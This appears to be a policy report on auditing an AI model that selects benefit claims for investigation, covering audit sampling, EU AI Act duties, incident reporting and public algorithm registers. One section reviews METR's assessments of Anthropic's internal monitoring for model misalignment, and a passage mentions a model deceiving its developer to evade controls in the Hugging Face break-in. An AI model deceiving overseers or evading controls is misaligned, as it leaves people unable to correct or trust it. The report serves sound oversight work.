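The board should first find out whether the dashboard includes all the cases, because every later check depends on it. This requires a count from another source. Suppose the payments office has records of 100 investigated paper claims in a month, but the dashboard covers only 80, of which 48 were unfounded, so it shows an unfounded share of 60 per cent. If all 20 missing investigations were unfounded, the true share is 68 per cent, and if none were, it is 48. The board should see that range until the agency finds the missing cases. Tamper-resistant logs don't solve this problem, because they protect only entries that somebody made.

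Next, the board should draw raw cases at random. It should choose them itself from the payments office's list, since a list taken from the model's logs can't include a case that the logs have lost. How much a clean sample proves depends on its size:

| Cases drawn, with no fault found | Share of all cases that could still be faulty (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
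| 300 | 1% |

The ten traces that members read before each meeting help them understand the system, but they are a weak check on the dashboard's figures. The board would need to check about 300 cases to confirm that the agency is losing no more than 1 per cent of its logs, the level at which it has to report a problem. The work is tedious, but a clerk could draw 300 claim numbers and look them up in a few days.

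Checking the investigators' decisions takes longer. The agency records 200 cases a month as real errors, and an experienced investigator from another agency could re-examine 50 of them. If ten of the 50 turn out to be slips that made no difference to what the claimant was owed, perhaps 40 of the 200 are not real errors. The unfounded share would then be 68 per cent instead of 60, with a range of roughly 64 to 73, so the agency may already be over its limit of 70.

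After that, someone outside the claims team should recalculate the main figures. The board gives this person the raw records and the indicator sheet, but not the published figures. If the two sets of figures differ, either someone made a mistake or the agency is no longer following its own definition. The phone-number change would show up immediately in this check. When the agency has a good reason to change a definition, it should report the figure under both versions for a year.

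### What outsiders know

Complaints and outside reports can reveal faults missing from the agency's records and help estimate how many faults nobody has found. Suppose the agency's logs list 30 claimants whose payments it wrongly stopped, an advice charity knows of 20, and 12 people are on both lists. The logs then include 60 per cent of the charity's cases. If they include the same share of all such cases, the total is 30/0.6, or 50. The two lists together cover 38 people, so another 12 are on neither list.

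This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the people who contact the charity are also the ones who complain to the agency, the true total will be higher than the estimate.

Outsiders discover most of the AI failures that become public. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. Internal monitoring found 24 of them, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

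The true share found by internal monitoring is probably higher, because an organisation that finds a fault early and fixes it quietly may never appear in the database. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, this also means the 24 may come from unusually well-run organisations.

They found at least partial compliance with the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after sale in 87.5 per cent of the incidents that internal monitoring had detected, against 5.3 per cent of the others. This comparison, their most striking, is weaker than it looks because they coded compliance automatically, from keywords in the incident reports and from how the incident came to light. An incident that internal monitoring had found was therefore likely to count as compliant almost by definition. A news story that doesn't mention monitoring is also poor evidence that there was none, and they had not yet compared the automatic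 coding with expert judgement.

Many of the incidents also predate the duties. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the duties for high-risk systems like the agency's begin only in December 2027. The finding that 77 per cent of incidents showed no evidence of the required monitoring therefore doesn't show how often companies break the law. The 5 per cent figure is still a good reason for the board to take complaints seriously when its dashboard shows nothing wrong.

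A regulator can also compare what an organisation files with what it publishes elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report their moderation decisions, such as removing a post, to a public Transparency Database that opened in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the first 100 days, and checked them against the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies. They partly blamed the database's structure, which did not always suit what the platforms had to report.

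In a separate study of 156 million records from two months, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. X also reported that it made all its decisions without automation, while most decisions on the other platforms involved it. TikTok may moderate far more, or the two companies may count decisions differently, and it's impossible to tell which from the records alone. A regulator that receives figures from thirteen benefits agencies will have the same problem unless all thirteen use one indicator sheet.

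The European Commission later revised the database's required fields to match new templates for the platforms' transparency reports. The changes took effect in July 2025 and should make cross-checking easier, but they also make records from before and after that date harder to compare.

### Testing the alarms

An alarm that has never gone off may be broken, so the agency can test it by feeding invented results into a test copy of the dashboard, with 80 per cent of paper investigations unfounded, and checking whether a message reaches the board's chair within the agreed five working days. It can also disconnect a data source and time how long anyone takes to notice. Only the chair and one technician should know the test dates. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents in 2026 and found gaps.

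Reviewers can also test a search by checking whether it finds known faults. After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is partly reassuring, but a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four, and the unknown ones may be harder to spot.

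Staff often know about a fault before it shows up in any indicator. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials the next day. Any of them could have told the regulator, at some risk to their job. The agency's investigators should be able to write to the board's chair without going through their managers, and the agency should promise in writing not to punish them for it. An anonymous channel should let the chair reply, because a first message often leaves out the claim number or the date. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, but the chair can check most of them against a few case files.

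### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are a good test of how much an outside reviewer can check when the company decides what the reviewer may see and publish. Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports on its models and gives METR a fuller version.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR read additional unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Anthropic responded to the criticism, and by May, METR (2026) expected it to revise the public version along lines the two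 had already discussed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers, among other things, the risk that a model might work against its developers' intentions, and how the company monitors its models internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions at its request.

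METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and late October, it saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

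The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have reassured a reader more than the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An overseer who saw only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that they had.

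Most of METR's team thought that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were now improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check this result because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than a silent omission. But they still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it in a passage quoted by Brinsa.

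Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from what the report notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report's subject was different, though, and probably revealed less about how to build a better model.

Anthropic says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, gave this reason on 4 December when she refused a parliamentary committee's request for the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic can also point out that it invited METR in. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限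 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in October it gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Besides its commercial reasons, Anthropic argues that if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to faster progress is dangerous too. But the same argument would justify redacting almost any evidence about acceleration, however important, and Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, decides where to apply it.

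*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges notes that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. An accountant with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit. Gyges is right about Anthropic's control over that authority. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, so it can evidently refuse a reviewer. The record on independence is more favourable to METR, which has published several conclusions that Anthropic must have found unwelcome.

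### Should regulators see the raw data?

A regulator with direct access to raw data could run checks that the agency had not prepared for and would not have to rely on what the agency selected. Burnat and Davidson cite their earlier work on X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, where restricted access to data prevented outsiders from verifying what the companies reported.

The objections to a regulator keeping a copy of everything are serious. If all thirteen agencies are about the same size, they handle some 1.5 million claims a year, with details of people's income, health and housing. A copy of these records would attract thieves. The regulator would also need people able to interpret the data, and reading such data can be expensive, as METR found when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

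Confidentiality is a weaker objection than companies tend to suggest, because a regulator can read something without publishing it. Byrne (2026), who chairs the parliamentary committee, made this point to Anthropic on the day of its refusal and asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December. Trade secrets may still leak, and a committee of politicians may not be the safest place for them. To reduce that risk, a few named officials could read the document on the company's premises, on a computer that can't copy it.

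The benefits regulator could divide the data by sensitivity. Each agency would send it a monthly file with the claim number, model version, group, selection and outcome for every claim, but no names or case details. That is enough to recalculate the main indicators. For anything more, the regulator's staff would read the full files at the agency, or have the agency run a calculation under supervision and give them only the totals.

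Visits can be infrequent if nobody can predict them. If the regulator picks two of the thirteen agencies at random each quarter, each agency has about an even chance of at least one visit in a year. The regulator should also be able to visit at once after a serious complaint.

An ethics board usually has no legal right to see the model's complete logs or the records of every update, so the agency's contract with the software firm should give access to the board or an auditor it chooses. The board should ask for this before launch, while the agency still needs its approval.

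## Using the dashboard to meet legal duties

The EU's AI Act will require the software firm to monitor its model after sale and the benefits agency to monitor it in use. Both will have to keep logs. The agency's dashboard already holds much of the evidence they need for these separate duties. Published guides give different start dates for the duties.

### Which duties apply, and when

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because, according to its preamble on EUR-Lex, technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, shows that the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

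The Omnibus has caused some confusion about when these duties start. It postponed the part of Chapter III of the Act that contains the logging rules. Post-market monitoring (Article 72) and serious incident reporting (Article 73) are in Chapter IX, which has no later start date of its own. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of new laws, therefore lists both duties as in force since 2 August 2026.

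That is formally correct, but nobody has to do anything under either article yet. Both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, no system counts as high-risk, so duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national governments, explained this about the original proposal, and the final law works the same way.

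The marked-up text from Osborne Clarke gives these dates:

| System | When logging, monitoring and incident duties take effect |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that decide who receives benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on sale by those dates | When their design changes significantly |
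| The same, if intended for public authorities | When their design changes significantly, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The agency is a public authority and already uses the model, so it may have until August 2030 to comply. The deadline depends on when the firm sold the first copy of that type and model, so a fourteenth agency could buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and have the same deadline. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still give 31 December 2030 for older systems used by public authorities, and an agency that relied on that date would be almost five months late.

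The grace period gives the firm a reason to put off design changes, including ones that would help paper claimants, because all the duties apply at once if it significantly changes the model's design after 2 December 2027. The agency's contract should therefore require the firm to provide monitoring data from a fixed date, whatever the Act's timetable.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale by then. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may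 not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### From duty to evidence

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after sale and in use. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Logs for those systems must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The Act lists no fields for the agency's model, so the agency should write the ones it needs into its contract.

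The firm's monitoring duty is too broad for one agency's dashboard to satisfy. The firm must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime and, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 72*, the amended text, says that deployers may provide this data but does not require them to. The firm therefore needs an agreement with all thirteen agencies. The monthly file without names, suggested earlier for the regulator, would also work for the firm.

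The monitoring plan belongs in the technical documentation that the firm prepares before sale. The Commission was originally due to impose a template by February 2026, but now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one. That is three months before the duties begin, too late for a firm that wants a year of baseline data. The indicator sheet for unfounded investigations already contains most of what a plan would need for that measure.

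The agency and the firm could divide the work like this:

| Duty | Evidence | Dashboard panel | Responsible person | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in logging (Article 12) | A complete trace of one test claim | Possible causes | Firm's product manager | Before sale |
| Keep logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Share of claims with a log; date of the oldest log | Gaps | Firm's product manager and head of claims analysis, each for the logs they control | At least six months; longer if appeals are open |
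| Monitor the system in use (Article 26) | Results for each group, beside the performance the firm declared | Results by group; change over time | Head of claims analysis | Monthly, by the agency's own rule |
| Monitor after sale (Article 72) | Results from all thirteen agencies, by version | The firm's own display | Firm's head of monitoring | Throughout the system's life |
| Warn of a risk and suspend use (Article 26) | The alert, the case files and the decision | Decision | Agency's director | Without undue delay |
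| Report a serious incident (Article 73) | Timeline, people affected and likely cause | People affected; possible causes | Firm's compliance manager | Two, ten or 15 days |

The agency needs a declared figure to compare with the third row. Before selling the model, the firm must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, and its instructions must state the accuracy users can expect. If the stated figure is that 40 per cent of selected claims will contain a real error, the agency can draw a line at 40 per cent on its control chart. A fall below that line may have legal consequences, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a system that misses its documented performance as malfunctioning.

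A firm could protect itself by declaring a low performance figure, or one that covers all claimants together. The Act requires it to state performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so the agency should ask for figures for each group before it buys.

Checking for discrimination may also require data that the agency is not normally allowed to use, such as ethnic origin. The Omnibus now lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Nobody outside the agency may have access to the data, and the agency must delete them once the bias has been corrected. The agency would therefore have to do the calculation itself and show the board only the totals.

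### A serious incident at the agency

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last of these is the most likely at a benefits agency. The Commission's draft guidance limits it to significant interference with rights on a large scale, and gives the example of a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. The final guidance may set a different threshold.

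Suppose the firm releases a redesigned model, version 3.0, on 1 July 2028, and the redesign brings the Act's duties into effect. Nobody notices that the new model treats a translated document as a sign of error. On Monday 2 October investigators finish the last of July's 100 paper cases. The dashboard shows that 81 were unfounded, well over the 70 per cent limit, and alerts the head of claims analysis.

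She reads ten case files, and eight contain translated documents. She then counts all 100:

| July's paper cases | Selected | Unfounded |
|---|---|---|
| With translated documents | 70 | 63 (90%) |
| Without | 30 | 18 (60%) |

Before the update, about ten of the 100 paper claims selected each month had translated documents. The unfounded share among the other claims is still 60 per cent, as at launch, so the whole increase comes from the translated ones. The same fault has probably affected the claims selected in August and September, which would bring the total to about 210 people.

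By Wednesday the agency's lawyer thinks this may be indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin, which the EU's Race Equality Directive forbids in social security. The agency must now tell the firm immediately, and then the market surveillance authority. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the firm has not answered after another 24 hours, the agency takes over the firm's duty to report.

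The firm has to decide whether the model caused the harm. An indirect cause is enough, so it doesn't matter that a human investigator stopped the payments. The firm runs versions 2.2 and 3.0 on July's claims, using a copy of the system. The old version selects ten paper claims with translated documents and the new one selects 70, which makes a causal link very likely. The log of settings also matters, because the draft guidance excludes harm from unexpected misuse. If the agency had changed the cut-off against the firm's instructions, the firm might argue that it had nothing to report.

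The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines. The firm must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means harm to people's collective interests in several member states.

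| Date in 2028 | What happens | Latest date allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 October | The alert arrives, and the agency saves the logs, settings and model version | – |
| Wednesday 4 October | The agency identifies a possible serious incident and stops the model selecting paper claims | Without undue delay |
| Thursday 5 October | The agency tells the firm and the authority | 5 October, under the draft guidance |
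| Friday 6 October | The firm finds a likely causal link and sends an incomplete first report | 17 October, counting from the alert |
| Friday 13 October | The authority takes appropriate measures | 13 October, seven days after the report |
| Later | The firm sends the complete report | No fixed date in Article 73 |

The 15 days could run from the alert on 2 October or from the firm's first knowledge of the incident on 5 October, which would move the deadline to 20 October. Article 73 refers to the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, and lawyers could argue about that phrase. The earlier date is safer, especially as an incomplete first report is allowed.

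The agency can't tell whether the two-day limit applies, because only the firm knows where else it has sold the model. If the thirteen agencies are in three countries and all run version 3.0, the fault may be a widespread infringement. The draft guidance gives environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions as examples of collective interests, so it is unclear whether fair treatment of benefit claimants would qualify. The firm should keep a current list of who runs which version, because two days is not long enough to compile one.

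Both organisations will want to repair the model quickly, but during its investigation the firm must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the cause. The draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes and overwritten training data or logs. Stopping the model from selecting paper claims protects claimants, and it preserves the evidence if the agency has saved the old settings.

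The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date when the company knew it had to report. The incident began on 1 July and nobody detected it until 2 October, and this delay will interest the authority. A chart of selected claims by type of document would have shown the jump from 10 to 70 by the end of July, so nobody would have had to wait for investigators to finish. The agency had no such chart because nobody had expected translated documents to matter. However, the firm could have found the problem before the release by running both versions on old claims.

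### What other authorities receive

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical devices has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause one if they happened again. The limit is five working days when the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Some high-risk devices also require annual reports, but most AI devices reach the market by a route that doesn't require them. These rules work much better for a pump that stops than for a model that slowly gets worse at reading scans, because each tumour the model misses looks like an ordinary human error.

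Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise gave its incomplete account of the San Francisco crash in one of these reports. A June 2025 amendment to the order gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes and let them report minor crashes of driverless cars monthly. The reports do not include the total distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. A dashboard that shows 300 unfounded investigations without the total of 500 has the same problem.

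Financial supervisors come closest to receiving live data. EU investment firms must report their trades by the end of the next working day, and each report identifies any algorithm responsible for the decision. Banks file regular returns and must notify their supervisor of a major IT failure within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after discovering it. These reports would not necessarily reveal a lending model that discriminates without any software fault, so banks and insurers with equivalent reporting duties will still have to report breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The draft guidance gives the example of a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

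California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so an event like the Hugging Face break-in would probably have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

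| Regime | What the authority receives | Time limit for incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Incident notices; other documents on request | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| US medical devices | Incident notices; annual reports on some devices | 5 working days or 30 days |
| US automated vehicles | Incident notices; monthly reports of minor crashes | 5 days |
| EU finance | Trades by the next working day; regular returns; incident notices | 24 hours at most for major IT failures |
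| California, frontier models | Incident notices; summaries about internal use every three months | 24 hours or 15 days |
| New York, frontier models | Mainly incident notices | 72 hours |

None of these authorities has a live view of an AI system's behaviour. They learn about a problem only after the company has recognised it, and Mumtaz and colleagues found that companies' own monitoring revealed few of the failures that became public. A dashboard with a good alert therefore helps the regulator even if the regulator never sees the dashboard. The shortest deadlines leave no time to start collecting evidence, so the company needs logs and version records that it can search the same day.

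### Evidence, but not proof of compliance

A dashboard's charts cannot by themselves show that a system conforms with the AI Act, so a software supplier would have no basis for putting a green tick beside each article. The provider also needs evidence about the system's risk management, training data, documentation and human oversight, much of which consists of decisions and procedures.

Even the measurable requirements have no official pass mark. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and systems that are "as resilient as possible" against errors, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). A benchmark score is therefore a stand-in for the legal requirement. COMPL-AI, the set of tests behind BNP Paribas's dashboard, is one group's interpretation of the Act, and a court might interpret it differently. Technical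 standards will help, because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply. But the standards are voluntary, and the presumption covers only the requirements they address.

The case of the translated documents shows that a dashboard can help with only part of a legal test. Under the Race Equality Directive, a neutral-looking practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The dashboard can provide evidence of the disadvantage, but whether the practice was necessary is a matter for legal argument, however accurate the figures are.

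The agency could meet every duty in the AI Act and still break data protection law, or stop someone's payments without the notice that national benefits law requires. The panel should therefore have a heading such as "Evidence for Article 15", with the gaps listed below. A heading such as "Article 15: compliant" should appear only above a signed legal opinion, with its date and the model version it covers.

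### Do recorded warnings create liability?

The agency's lawyers may worry that the dashboard will help people sue. If the page shows 81 per cent in October and the agency does nothing until January, a claimant's lawyer can use the dashboard's record to prove that the agency knew in October. Many legal systems punish ignoring a known danger more severely than carelessness, so the record could increase both the agency's chance of losing and the penalty if it does. A cautious manager might conclude that it is safer not to split the figures by group.

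This would be a poor defence. Courts often ask what an organisation should have known, as well as what it knew. Once the Act's duties apply, failing to monitor is a breach. A deployer that breaks its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, though each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies. The agency must also keep its logs, so the claimant's expert could later calculate the same 81 per cent from them. In the meantime, the fault would cause about 21 extra unfounded investigations of paper claims every month, and each person investigated might have a claim.

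Withholding evidence can be risky for the software firm too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not lost benefits, so it would not help most of the agency's claimants. It gives companies that make medical AI or driverless cars a much stronger reason to keep good records. Cruise's criminal fine was for a false report about its crash, not for having recorded the crash.

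According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, the European Commission has made clear in its reporting template for general-purpose models that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, the facts in the report may still help a claimant.

The lawyers are right that an unanswered warning is dangerous. The agency should therefore set only thresholds that it has the staff to follow up, and record a response to each alert, even if staff checked ten case files and found nothing wrong. Staff should write what they observed, such as "63 of 70 unfounded", and leave conclusions about discrimination to the lawyers, whose advice belongs in a separate file. The agency should also set deletion dates for records in advance and suspend deletion as soon as someone complains, because a log deleted after a complaint looks much worse than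 a high figure.

If an agency chooses its own dashboard indicators, fear of liability can still lead it to leave out the ones most likely to embarrass it. A regulator can reduce this temptation by requiring all thirteen agencies to track the same short list of indicators, including results by group, so that no agency exposes itself more than the others by collecting the data.

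## Publishing the dashboard and its effect on public trust

So far, only the benefits agency's ethics board, the software firm and the authorities have seen anything from the dashboard. The agency could also publish part of it. Governments often hope that such openness will make people trust them more. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the British government's Data in government blog, calls it "key to maintaining public trust".

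### Trust and trustworthiness

A claimant trusts the agency's model if she is willing to rely on it, while the trustworthiness of the model and the people who run it depends on whether the model works and treats people fairly. A system can be trusted without being trustworthy, or trustworthy without being trusted. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett notes that computer scientists try to build AI that people will trust, so that more people use it, while ethicists draw up principles for trustworthy AI.

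The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. If a dashboard achieves that, people will trust an agency less when its results get worse. A dashboard that increases trust in a bad system has therefore failed, even if people like it. Suppose the agency publishes an attractive page of overall figures while its model is wrongly treating translated documents as signs of error. Claimants who read the page may assume that the mistake is theirs and decide not to complain, so the board loses a warning about the problem.

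### What governments publish

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched the first city AI registers in September 2020. Their entries cover what a system does, which data it uses, how people supervise it and its risks. Helsinki began with a handful of systems, mostly chatbots. The Netherlands launched a national Algorithm Register in December 2022. It includes simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI, and a typical entry has a description, the impact assessments, the system's status and the date of the last change.

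The national register held 1,450 algorithm descriptions on 5 June 2026, 40 per cent more than in July 2025 (Algorithm Register, *Dashboard*, 2026). The dashboard charts the number of entries and participating organisations, but not how the algorithms behave.

Registration is voluntary, so nobody can tell how many algorithms are missing. Rotterdam had 28 entries in June 2026. Its audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a report by Bagchi (2025) for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Breda had registered none when Bagchi checked, though it had searched poor neighbourhoods for fraud without a legal basis.

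The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. In May 2025 the national audit office warned that staff looking for abuse could read the notes from the agency's conversations with these parents. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the agency still uses the algorithm and has not registered it. In a plan published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the finance ministry had promised that the agency would register its algorithms in 2026.

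Many existing entries are incomplete or unclear. The government's internal auditor checked 37 entries from ten national organisations, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results. Two-thirds of the entries had nothing in the field for impact assessments, and outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. The field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros. Half the organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, which would be a problem for an agency that buys its model from a software firm.

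In a second study, the auditor examined eight organisations and found measurable indicators that matched the algorithm's purpose in only two cases. Most of these organisations would therefore have to start measuring before they could publish a useful dashboard.

Official figures on the register's use are old. *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023), a parliamentary exchange, put the total at just over 10,000 visitors since the launch, or about 400 a week. The government meant the register mainly for citizens, but *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), a letter from the interior ministry, described a growing role for it among public bodies, supervisors and researchers. In the same letter, the ministry rejected, for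 the time being, a legal duty to register.

Britain has made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government. There were 59 records in May 2025 and 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared in 2026. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. This doesn't cover tools identified later or those of the public bodies attached to departments. The records explain why an organisation uses a tool and how it works, but they don't include recent error rates.

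### What Waymo publishes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a safety page that compares its cars' crash rates with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. It updates the page to match the federal schedule for crash reports. The page gives 95 per cent confidence intervals and separate figures for each city where Waymo's cars have driven far enough for a comparison.

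The update with data to March 2026 covers more than 220 million miles. According to EVwire's *Waymo safety update 220 million miles 94 percent fewer crashes*, Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. This implies about three crashes where 48 were expected. Chance has a large effect on a count this small, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 82 to 99 per cent.

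Results for a single city can be weaker than they sound. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, while a typical driver would have had 1.2 on average over the same distance. But that driver would still have had about a 30 per cent chance of having none.

The headline figures are also totals since Waymo began, so they change slowly when performance worsens. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. If its rate of such crashes doubled for the next three months while it drove 4 million miles a week, that figure would fall only to 79 per cent. Readers can see recent performance by subtracting the previous release's totals from the latest ones. The agency should publish monthly figures so that recent changes are visible.

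Outsiders can check some of what a dashboard publishes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used federal crash data from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human* adds that the comparison has important qualifications. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explain their methods in the journal article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which gives critics specific methods to dispute.

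| | What it shows | How complete and current | Evidence of use | Behaviour over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki and Amsterdam registers | Purpose, data, oversight and risks | Amsterdam has 69 entries in the national register | Little | No |
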